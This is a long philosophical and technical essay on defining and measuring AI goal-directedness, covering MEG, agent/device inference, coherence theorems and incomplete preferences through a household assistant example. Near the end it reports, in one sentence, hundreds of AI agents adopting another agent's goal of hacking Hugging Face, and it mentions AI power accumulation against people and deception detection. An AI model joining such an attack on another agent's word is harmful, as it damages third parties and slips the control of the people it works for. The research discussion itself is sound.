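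*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies these conditions to ChatGPT. ChatGPT fails individuality, because people build and maintain it, and it is unclear whether "the system" would be the text, the model or the hardware. It fails normativity, because its training goals come from outside and nothing is at stake for it. It partly fails asymmetry, because it reacts to prompts, although tools and a loop that feeds its output back to it make it less passive. The result would be much the same for a deployed household assistant, which carries on as before if it lets the bills reach 430 dollars, whereas a bacterium that stops finding sugar dies. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, so an artificial system whose actions sustained its own organisation could pass.

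This test seems too strict for the question of lasting goals. An assistant could keep to the 400-dollar limit in every conversation for ten years, even if the family paid for its servers and chose its goal. But Barandiaran and colleagues do ask what makes a system one thing, while the graded accounts mostly assume that it is one.

### The same profile with one goal or many

Suppose two families have assistants with the same model, tools, scheduler and storage for notes. One assistant treats everything it does as part of keeping the household within its means, so it checks the budget when the son asks for a streaming service. The other has separate jobs for bills, entertainment and the garden, and plans each a year ahead without considering the others. In March it buys a subscription as part of the entertainment job, in April it pays to cancel it as part of the bills job, and in May it buys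 it again for entertainment.

Both assistants start their own runs, act through the same accounts, make long plans and give reasons for them, so they could have identical scores on all five of Dung's dimensions. The second assistant doesn't defend the 400-dollar limit in many kinds of situation, and a supporter of the framework might reply that this makes it less goal-directed. But each of its jobs could cover a wide range of situations within its own area, and Dung gives no rule for combining several goals into one score. The other frameworks have the same gap. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, balancing subgoals raises a system's goal complexity, but each separate job could involve plenty of balancing. A broader range of tasks also raises a system's generality, whether or not the tasks are related.

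Dung suggests that goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning all bear on whether an AI system could accumulate power against people's interests. That danger also depends on unity, which is not one of Dung's five dimensions. Dung defends the dimensions as useful, and by that standard there is a good case for adding unity.

For a rough measure, researchers could give an assistant a hundred requests that conflict with a goal from another conversation and count how often it makes the same trade-off. But unity across tasks, unity across parts and persistence over time can each occur without the others, so one extra dimension would probably not be enough. The researchers would also need a rule for counting goals. The second assistant's three jobs could be counted as one goal, "Keep the family happy", and the first assistant's budget could equally be counted as twelve goals a year, one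 for each month.

The score would also depend on where they drew the system's boundary. The second assistant's jobs are badly disunited as a group, though each job on its own is a well-organised system with a single goal. The five existing dimensions describe an agent that somebody has already picked out, whereas unity helps to determine how many agents there are.

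## The view that a system is an agent when goals predict its behaviour

If the household assistant books a plumber for the wrong day, the family will ask what it was trying to do, not about its weights. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the subject, calls for precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" and uses a similar example of an AI agent that books the wrong flight. Some philosophers and computer scientists think the family's question already points to a definition, on which a system has a goal to the extent that ascribing the goal to it predicts what it does.

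The view comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's material make-up. The design stance assumes the system will work as designed. In the intentional stance, an observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's description of this method. We can predict from the design stance that the assistant's loop will stop when the model's output contains no tool call, and from the intentional stance that the assistant will try another plumber if the first one is busy.

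Goals may still be objective on this view, as Dennett argued for belief in his 1981 essay *True Believers*. He drew on two accounts. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can only make good guesses about. On the other, it is more like having style or talent. Dennett concluded that belief is objective, but that an observer can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and confirm it only by checking whether the predictions succeed.

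This method is hard to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's approach but warns that a model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

Even so, the method works fairly well for beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. For example, a model might estimate a patient's probability of kidney disease, decide whether to order a test, and accept or refuse a bet. They then inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Predictions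 for weaker models were much worse. But most of the decision prompts supplied the payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show that the models had goals of their own.

### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) supplies a formula, which Dennett did not, for when the intentional stance predicts better than the alternatives. It compares the hypothesis that a system is a "device", which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, with the hypothesis that it is an "agent", which chooses the actions that best serve some utility function.

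They start with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, so physics describes it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play go well without searching ahead, is much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its long list of weights.

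To make the comparison exact, the observer records a history h of what the system observed and did. Averaging the predictions of all the devices under consideration gives P(h | device), and averaging over all the candidate goals gives P(h | agent). If both hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | h) = P(h | agent) / (P(h | agent) + P(h | device)).

Each agent in this calculation takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and mistakenly takes some other action with probability ε. The observer averages over the possible values of ε.

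Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device chose its next move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
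|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent hypothesis about 940 times as likely as the device hypothesis. The clumsy path also favours an agent, because a simple rule would hardly ever reach that balloon.

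On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another before reaching it. The device hypothesis scored 64.5, lower than the 92.1 for an agent with one fixed goal, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent hypothesis scored 30.3. On this account, a system can clearly be an agent without keeping the same goal.

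The result also depends on the observer's assumptions. If the observer considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight, the agent hypothesis can gain only a limited advantage, however long the record, because any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a planning program of fixed length. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as length, which gives less weight to devices that plan.

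### A goal for every behaviour

Almost any system's behaviour fits some goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist looks for combinations of a goal and an environment in which those responses would be optimal. The environment represents what the system "believes", so it need not resemble the real one.

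Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. McGregor and colleagues also proved that a behaviour is the only optimal one for some pair exactly when it is deterministic, meaning it involves no chance. For any deterministic system, a theorist can invent an environment in which any departure from what the system does makes success impossible. A stone rolling downhill, for example, behaves optimally in an environment where success requires rolling in exactly that way. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question Orseau and colleagues' assumption that behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents.

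Orseau and colleagues have a good reply. Their test checks whether goals that the observer listed and weighted beforehand predict the behaviour better than devices do, so finding some goal that fits is not enough. The stone's made-up goal would be at least as complicated as a direct description of its path. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot yet rank interpretations, and that explaining a real agent this way would rarely be fruitful. Their theorem does show that whether a system counts as an agent depends heavily on which goals the observer allows in advance.

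Another of their results is that a system that is optimal for a goal and a set of beliefs now will also be optimal at the next step for an updated version of both. This can fail when memory is limited. In a classic puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has gone by. The best plan is to leave at random, and no interpretation that updates this way fits that plan. An assistant with incomplete notes might likewise not know whether it has already emailed the internet provider.

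Other researchers look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and a goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish goals stored in the system from goals it only appears to have.

### Measuring goal-directedness against chance

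MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Under this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that assuming it optimises U predicts its decisions better than random guessing. This avoids having to choose between classifying the system as an agent and classifying it as a device.

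This requires a model of what a system optimising U would do. A model of perfect optimisation would give any mistake a probability of zero, so a single mistake would ruin the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take, for each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random one that reaches that level. A less random policy would include habits that the goal doesn't explain. For instance, the goal of booking a plumber gives no reason to expect the assistant to try plumbers in alphabetical order.

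The definition is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, and π′ ranges over the most random policies for U. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information D depends on, and |D| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse knows which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With natural logarithms, the calculation is as follows:

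1. The most random policies for U go towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The number β measures how reliably the mouse pursues U. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and as β grows it almost always gets the cheese.
2. The policy that best predicts this mouse has β = log 2, which gives a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.
3. The average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.
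4. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69.
5. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese and a mouse that always runs away from it both score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues accept the equal scores because they want to measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident, but they point out that a minus sign could mark avoidance.

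They proved three properties of the measure. One is that multiplying U by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. An older method lacks this property. If we double the value of cheese, its predictions for the mouse that always finds the cheese improve from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's behaviour hasn't changed.

The score also lies between 0 and the sum of log |D| over all decisions. A completely random policy scores 0, and a policy that is uniquely the best or worst for U scores the maximum. Ten two-way decisions allow a score of up to 6.9, so we can't directly compare raw scores from long and short jobs.

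A system scores 0 for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. For example, the household assistant may search for the weather forecast every morning, but it cannot be goal-directed towards sunshine because it cannot affect the weather.

If the utility function U is unknown, the researcher can choose some target variables T and take the highest score that any utility function over T achieves. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the researcher effectively has three functions to try: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and indifference.

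### Finding long-term goals in short-term behaviour

It would be useful to detect an assistant's goals for the next decade without waiting a decade. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem on "pseudo-terminal goals" goes some way towards this. Suppose that a system's decisions D affect a later outcome T only through an earlier state S. More exactly, once we know S, the decisions tell us nothing more about T. Then

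MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D).

The proof gives each state s the average utility of the outcomes that follow it, U_S(s) = Σ_t P(t | s) U_T(t). Any policy then has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T, so both functions predict the same behaviour. Judged by its behaviour, the system therefore looks at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state, which is a means, as towards the later outcome.

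Suppose the family suspects that the assistant is working towards a particular state of their finances in ten years. If it is, its score for the state of the household tomorrow must be at least as high as its score for that distant outcome. A low score for tomorrow would therefore rule out strong goal-directedness towards the distant outcome, but a high score wouldn't show that the distant goal exists, because an assistant that cared only about tomorrow could also get one.

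Choosing S is also difficult. Tomorrow's bank balance is not enough, because today's decisions also affect the future through contracts and the notes that later runs will read. But if S includes a full log of what the assistant saw and did, some utility function over S will fit almost any consistent behaviour, and the high score will mean little. The theorem is most useful when a short list of variables covers every route from today's decisions to the distant outcome, and such a list is hard to find for a household.

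### A cliff and a wider goal

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it up an extra square with probability 0.3. The agent earns 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

One experiment replaced some of the best moves with mistakes. As the mistake rate setting rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to close to zero. The score for the utility function found to best predict the behaviour fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

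The measure seems to penalise occasional mistakes heavily, since an error-free policy scored 37.8 for the actual reward. This is probably because MEG assumes that an imperfect agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while these policies were as likely to step towards the cliff by mistake as to make a harmless detour. An assistant that was as likely to make serious mistakes as minor ones could receive a similarly low score for a goal it was pursuing.

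In the other experiment, the policies were optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit because more policies reach it by luck, which explains the drop in the middle column. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its path better than the actual goal does. In the first row, the search did worse than the actual reward. The search uses a neural network that can miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.

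### The choice of variables and environment

MacDermott and colleagues admit that their measure depends heavily on which variables the researcher chooses. If the targets are the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. They conclude that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. For the household assistant, the month's total bill or the arrival of a plumber would be a better choice. The score can be misleadingly low if the researcher leaves out the variable the system is pursuing, and it can change if the researcher divides an outcome into finer categories. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence from the chosen variables only, so a low score does not establish that the system has no goals.

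Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, and it may take too much compute for large problems. The experiments were small enough to run on a laptop.

Two policies that differ only in their first move can receive very different scores, because that move can lead them to spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment. A goal that predicts behaviour in one setting may also fail to predict it in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that this problem remains even if the system is competent and the observer can see how well every outcome serves its goal.

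Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each affects patients like those it has seen. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree about all the earlier patients. In one model, the first treatment will now succeed 20% of the time and the second 80%, while in the other the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI could have learned either model, so we cannot predict from its past behaviour which treatment it will choose. In other cases, we can use past behaviour to rule out some choices, especially when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

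Deliberately changing a system's environment can help show whether it is an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects, and give algorithms for finding them from causal experiments. MacDermott and colleagues object that the result depends on which variables the researcher labels as "mechanisms"; a mouse, for example, counts as an agent only with those labels. But they also suggest that such interventions could help separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal states, partly because behaviour alone reveals a goal only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold for language models.

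### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like these. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for living and artificial agents, divide them into four, and claim that each requires a prior commitment by the observer. They call a full set of these commitments a "reference frame".

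An observer has to draw a boundary to decide whether a system is an individual. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes, a point for which Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents*. The household assistant starts its own runs only if the observer counts the scheduler as part of it, as with Dung's scale of autonomy.

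The observer needs a way to separate meaningful goals from silly ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The remaining condition is that the system adapts. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but not in the sense of changing its output for the same input.

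Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. They make a strong case that anyone who reports a degree of agency should also report the frame. But they go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary, because they also suggest choosing frames by their power to predict or explain. For example, a frame that includes the scheduler predicts the assistant's monthly runs better than one that leaves it out.

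The word "frame" also recalls physics, where speed depends on the observer's frame but is still measurable. Physicists have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but no such rules exist yet for agency, so researchers who draw different boundaries can't easily tell whether their results agree.

### Whether anyone can measure it objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

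Some of their examples are easy to answer. MEG gives every mouse a score of 0 if the grid contains no cheese. They concede this in a footnote, but argue that any agent in such a grid counts as goal-directed towards cheese, because random wandering is as good as any strategy. They are also unsure whether the measure works when the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The score is again 0, because all policies then have the same expected utility and the most random of them is the coin toss.

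The mouse in the empty grid still exposes a weakness in MEG. The mouse may be searching hard because it expects cheese, but MEG accounts only for what the mouse's actions can actually achieve. To tell whether the mouse is looking for cheese, a researcher would have to put it in a grid that sometimes contains some.

Rajcic and Søgaard's granularity argument is more troublesome. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want this piece or any piece, may want to eat it now or later, or may just want to stop being hungry. These possible goals differ in the conditions they include, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which one the mouse has.

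Experimenters can try to distinguish between two descriptions of the mouse's goal by running more tests, such as swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse beforehand. If both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every test, the measure gives them the same score, and Dennett's followers needn't think there is a further fact to discover. But the descriptions may still predict different behaviour in untested situations, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

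The CliffWorld results also support Rajcic and Søgaard here. With four goal squares, the policy was known to be optimal for the actual reward, yet that reward scored 18.9 while the best function found scored 35.4. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the highest score would have chosen one that was too narrow. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that they meant to measure how far a system is optimising some goal, not which goal it has. This is a fair defence of the score, but the family still cannot tell whether their assistant wants bills under 400 dollars or bills as low as possible.

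In the two-mice argument, two mice smell the same cheese, observe each other's decisions and move at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG does not allow. Game theory can handle such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If mouse A sees mouse B walk away from the cheese, A must also work out whether B is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell.

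MacDermott and colleagues' method can handle this loop in several ways, because the researcher chooses the decision variables. The researcher can divide time into steps, so that each mouse reacts to the other's previous move and the loop disappears, or treat B as part of A's environment and score A alone. If the mice cooperate, the researcher can also score both sets of decisions together against one utility function. The calculation is still difficult, especially if B changes its strategy in response to A's, but a quantity can be objective even when it is hard to calculate.

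Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside systems would help identify their goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers could not identify from the weights which task a network had learned. This is evidence that goals cannot be read directly from weights, but it has little bearing on a measure of behaviour.

Researchers who fix the same variables, environment and permitted utility functions should all get the same MEG score for the same policy. This is a modest kind of objectivity, close to the one Dennett claimed for belief. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score depends on this frame as well as on the system. They are also open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, so the remaining disagreement is smaller than their title suggests.

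### One utility function or several

None of these authors gives a test for whether a system is one agent or several, but one can be inferred from their work. A system would be one agent to the extent that one utility function over the whole system predicts its behaviour better than separate functions for its parts or tasks. The closest precedent is the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's "unity condition". His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different inputs. Physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that unites just these behaviours, but the goal of getting food does.

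In the two families whose assistants have identical parts, both assistants often have to decide whether the family should have a streaming subscription. Half of these decisions come up in conversations about bills and half in conversations about entertainment. The assistant with a single budget says no 90% of the time in both kinds of conversation. The one with separate jobs says no 90% of the time when the subject is bills and yes 90% of the time when it is entertainment.

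With a single utility function that depends only on whether the family has the subscription, MEG is 0.37 per decision for the assistant with one budget. It is 0 for the assistant with separate jobs, because that assistant says yes half the time overall. With a separate utility function for each kind of conversation, MEG is 0.37 per decision for both assistants.

Separate functions can therefore fit past behaviour at least as well as a single function, because they can be identical. The single function can score better only if extra goals are penalised. In Orseau and colleagues' method, the penalty for specifying one of four equally likely goals is log 4, or about 1.39 on the same scale. A second goal would improve predictions enough to offset this penalty after about four decisions by the assistant with separate jobs, but never for the assistant with one budget. Another option is to infer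 a utility function from nine of an assistant's jobs and use it to predict the tenth, much as Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions of a kind they had left out.

We can test for persistence in the same way, by comparing how well one fixed goal and a goal that switches over time predict behaviour. For unity across parts, we can compare one goal for the whole group with a separate goal for each component. The two tests can give different results. According to *Math for AI safety*, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face in July 2026, after another AI agent gave it to them. That goal would presumably predict much of what they all did during the attack, but this wouldn't show that any of them kept it afterwards.

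The test's result depends on which variables the utility function can include. If these include the subject of the conversation, a single function can predict the behaviour of the assistant with separate jobs well, by favouring a subscription in conversations about entertainment and no subscription in conversations about bills. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the user's instruction among the target variables when a system takes its goals from instructions. An assistant that buys whatever the son asks for and cancels whatever his mother complains about would then count as one agent with the single goal of following instructions.

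## The view that a unified agent has consistent preferences

MacDermott and colleagues ask how well a utility function predicts a system's behaviour. Decision theorists instead start with preferences between pairs of options and work out what makes them all consistent. On this view, a system is one agent if all its choices, in every task and by every part, fit a single utility function.

### Four axioms

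The central result is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out its four conditions, or axioms. In plain words, they are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
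- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

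An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ pᵢ u(oᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome oᵢ.

The household assistant's choices could reveal such a utility function. Suppose it prefers lower bills, and we assign a utility of 1 to a monthly bill of $350 and 0 to a bill of $430. We then offer it a choice between a guaranteed bill of $390 and a gamble between $350 and $430, and adjust the odds until it is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the chance of $350 is 70%, the utility of $390 is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

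An assistant that treated the 400-dollar limit as absolute would refuse the gamble at any odds short of certainty. This violates continuity, so no ordinary utility function would fit its choices.

### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose three agents inside the assistant compare internet contracts, one on price, one on speed and one on reliability. The assistant prefers whichever of two contracts wins on at least two counts. The agents rank the contracts as follows, with 1 as the best:

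| Contract | Price | Speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose an assistant is made up of three agents, one ranking options by price, one by speed and one by reliability, and the assistant prefers whatever most of them prefer. A beats B on price and speed, B beats C on price and reliability, and C beats A on speed and reliability. Each agent's ranking is consistent, yet the assistant as a whole prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

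If each switch costs one dollar and the assistant thinks every improvement is worth that much, it will pay a dollar to switch from contract A to C, another to switch to B, and a third to switch back to A. The family will then have the contract it began with and be three dollars poorer.

Philosophers call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses such cases to defend the axioms as requirements of rationality. The agent has to know in advance which trades it will face, because otherwise the loss could be due to ignorance rather than its preferences.

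Inconsistent trade-offs can waste money even when preferences aren't circular. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Apart from complications with very large purchases, the administrator's spending must fit a single price per life, say 500,000 dollars, whether or not the administrator has such a price in mind. Otherwise, moving money from more expensive ways of saving lives to cheaper ones would save more people.

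The same reasoning applies to the family's time. While working on the bills, the assistant has the mother spend two hours on the phone to save 10 dollars. While working on the groceries, it pays 20 dollars for a delivery that saves her one hour. If it did neither, the family would have 10 more dollars and one more hour. Either choice might be reasonable by itself, so the waste comes from a lack of unity across tasks.

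### Why capable systems might become consistent

Yudkowsky calls such behaviour a dominated strategy, because another strategy does strictly better by the agent's own standards. Developers have reason to train this waste out of their systems, and a system that could examine its own decisions would have reason to correct it. This suggests that as systems become more capable, their behaviour will come closer to fitting one utility function. Arguments of this kind are called coherence arguments.

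Yudkowsky grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But any inconsistencies left in a system much more intelligent than people might be too subtle for people to notice.

The amount of computation required also limits the pressure towards consistency. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 overview of the dispute, cites an argument by Bales that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can take a lot of computation and bring only limited benefits. An assistant that checked every grocery order against every other trade-off in the family's life could easily spend more on computing than it saved.

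### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that consistency by itself predicts nothing. Any system, even a robot that only twitches, perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. McGregor and colleagues' rolling stone is optimal in much the same way.

This also means that the assistant that went in a circle may not be at fault. If it values switching contracts for its own sake, it bought three switches for a dollar each and lost nothing. The money pump is evidence of a fault only if we already know that the assistant cares about the contract and the money, and not about the history of switches.

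Shah thinks a goal should predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two tic-tac-toe programs that play exactly the same moves. One uses a lookup table that lists a move for every position. The other uses the minimax algorithm, which checks each possible move, the opponent's best reply and so on to the end of the game, then picks the move with the best guaranteed result.

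If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program computes its moves from the new rules and still plays perfectly, while the program with the table keeps making lines of three and loses to almost anyone. Only the minimax program seems to have been trying to win. Someone could still say that the other program's goal was to follow its table, and Shah admits to having no theory that separates such contrived goals from real ones.

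Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it overlooks an important connection between consistency and goals. Orseau and colleagues' preference for simple explanations, which counts against contrived goals, is one way to make that connection. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that pressure towards consistency is still pressure towards goals. This is plausible for a system that already has goals. If the assistant already cares about the family's money and time, the natural way to stop wasting them is to make the same trade-off everywhere, rather than to start valuing contract switching itself.

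Shah's reply seems logically right, and it doesn't rule out other reasons to expect goals. For example, developers who score an assistant on whether the plumber came and how much money is left are rewarding it for outcomes, and a system trained that way may well come to care about them. Shah also finds some arguments for expecting goal-directed AI plausible, but they depend on facts about how people build and train AI, which do not follow from the axioms.

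### Preferences with gaps

Thornley challenges coherence arguments by disputing the axiom of completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot makes it prefer that pot. If it has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg still doesn't give it one, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

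Forced choices hide these gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that the people whose preferences developers use to align AI systems generally have to pick one of two options and cannot report that they find them incomparable. Similarly, an experimenter who asked the assistant to choose between the egg and the album could not detect a gap in its preferences without also trying the extra dollar.

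Agents with gaps in their preferences are also vulnerable to a money pump. The agent starts with the egg and can swap it for the album. If it does, it can then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference between the items in either swap, so it might accept both and end up with the egg and a dollar less than it started with.

Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent must never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up the egg, it may not accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. Thornley argues that this rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. The rule also never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work backwards from its later choices to its earlier ones.

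An AI agent also needs memory to follow the rule. If a summary leaves out that the assistant once had the egg, the assistant may accept the egg minus a dollar in its next run without recognizing the problem.

Thornley concludes that there are no "coherence theorems" of the kind that writers on AI safety often cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms, but the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

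In the comments on Thornley's essay, Shah proved a small theorem that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley replied that ruling out cycles is not enough to establish a utility function. They came to agree on the mathematics, but not on whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

### Whether the gaps would last

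John Wentworth once held that a system with incomplete preferences need not be doing anything wrong. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed Wentworth's mind, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the argument with pizza. Two people share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both agree. Their utilities include:

| Topping | John | David |
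|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings.

Suppose that on 100 evenings John and David have mushroom pizza and are offered anchovy, and on another 100 they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If they keep both vetoes, they eat 100 mushroom and 100 anchovy pizzas, and their total utilities are 300 for John and 400 for David. If they sign a contract to give up both vetoes, they eat 100 anchovy and 100 pepperoni pizzas, and the totals rise to 400 and 500. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, the contract can lift each veto at random, just often enough to keep the expected number of anchovy pizzas the same.

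The contract gives John and David a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell infer that any system with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them. They also list weaknesses in the argument. For example, John and David must expect the same offers, and they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replied with a more formal version of Thornley's defence. Among the plans it now finds acceptable, the agent avoids any that was previously worse than another of them. Petersen proves that if an agent follows this rule and works backwards from later choices, it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

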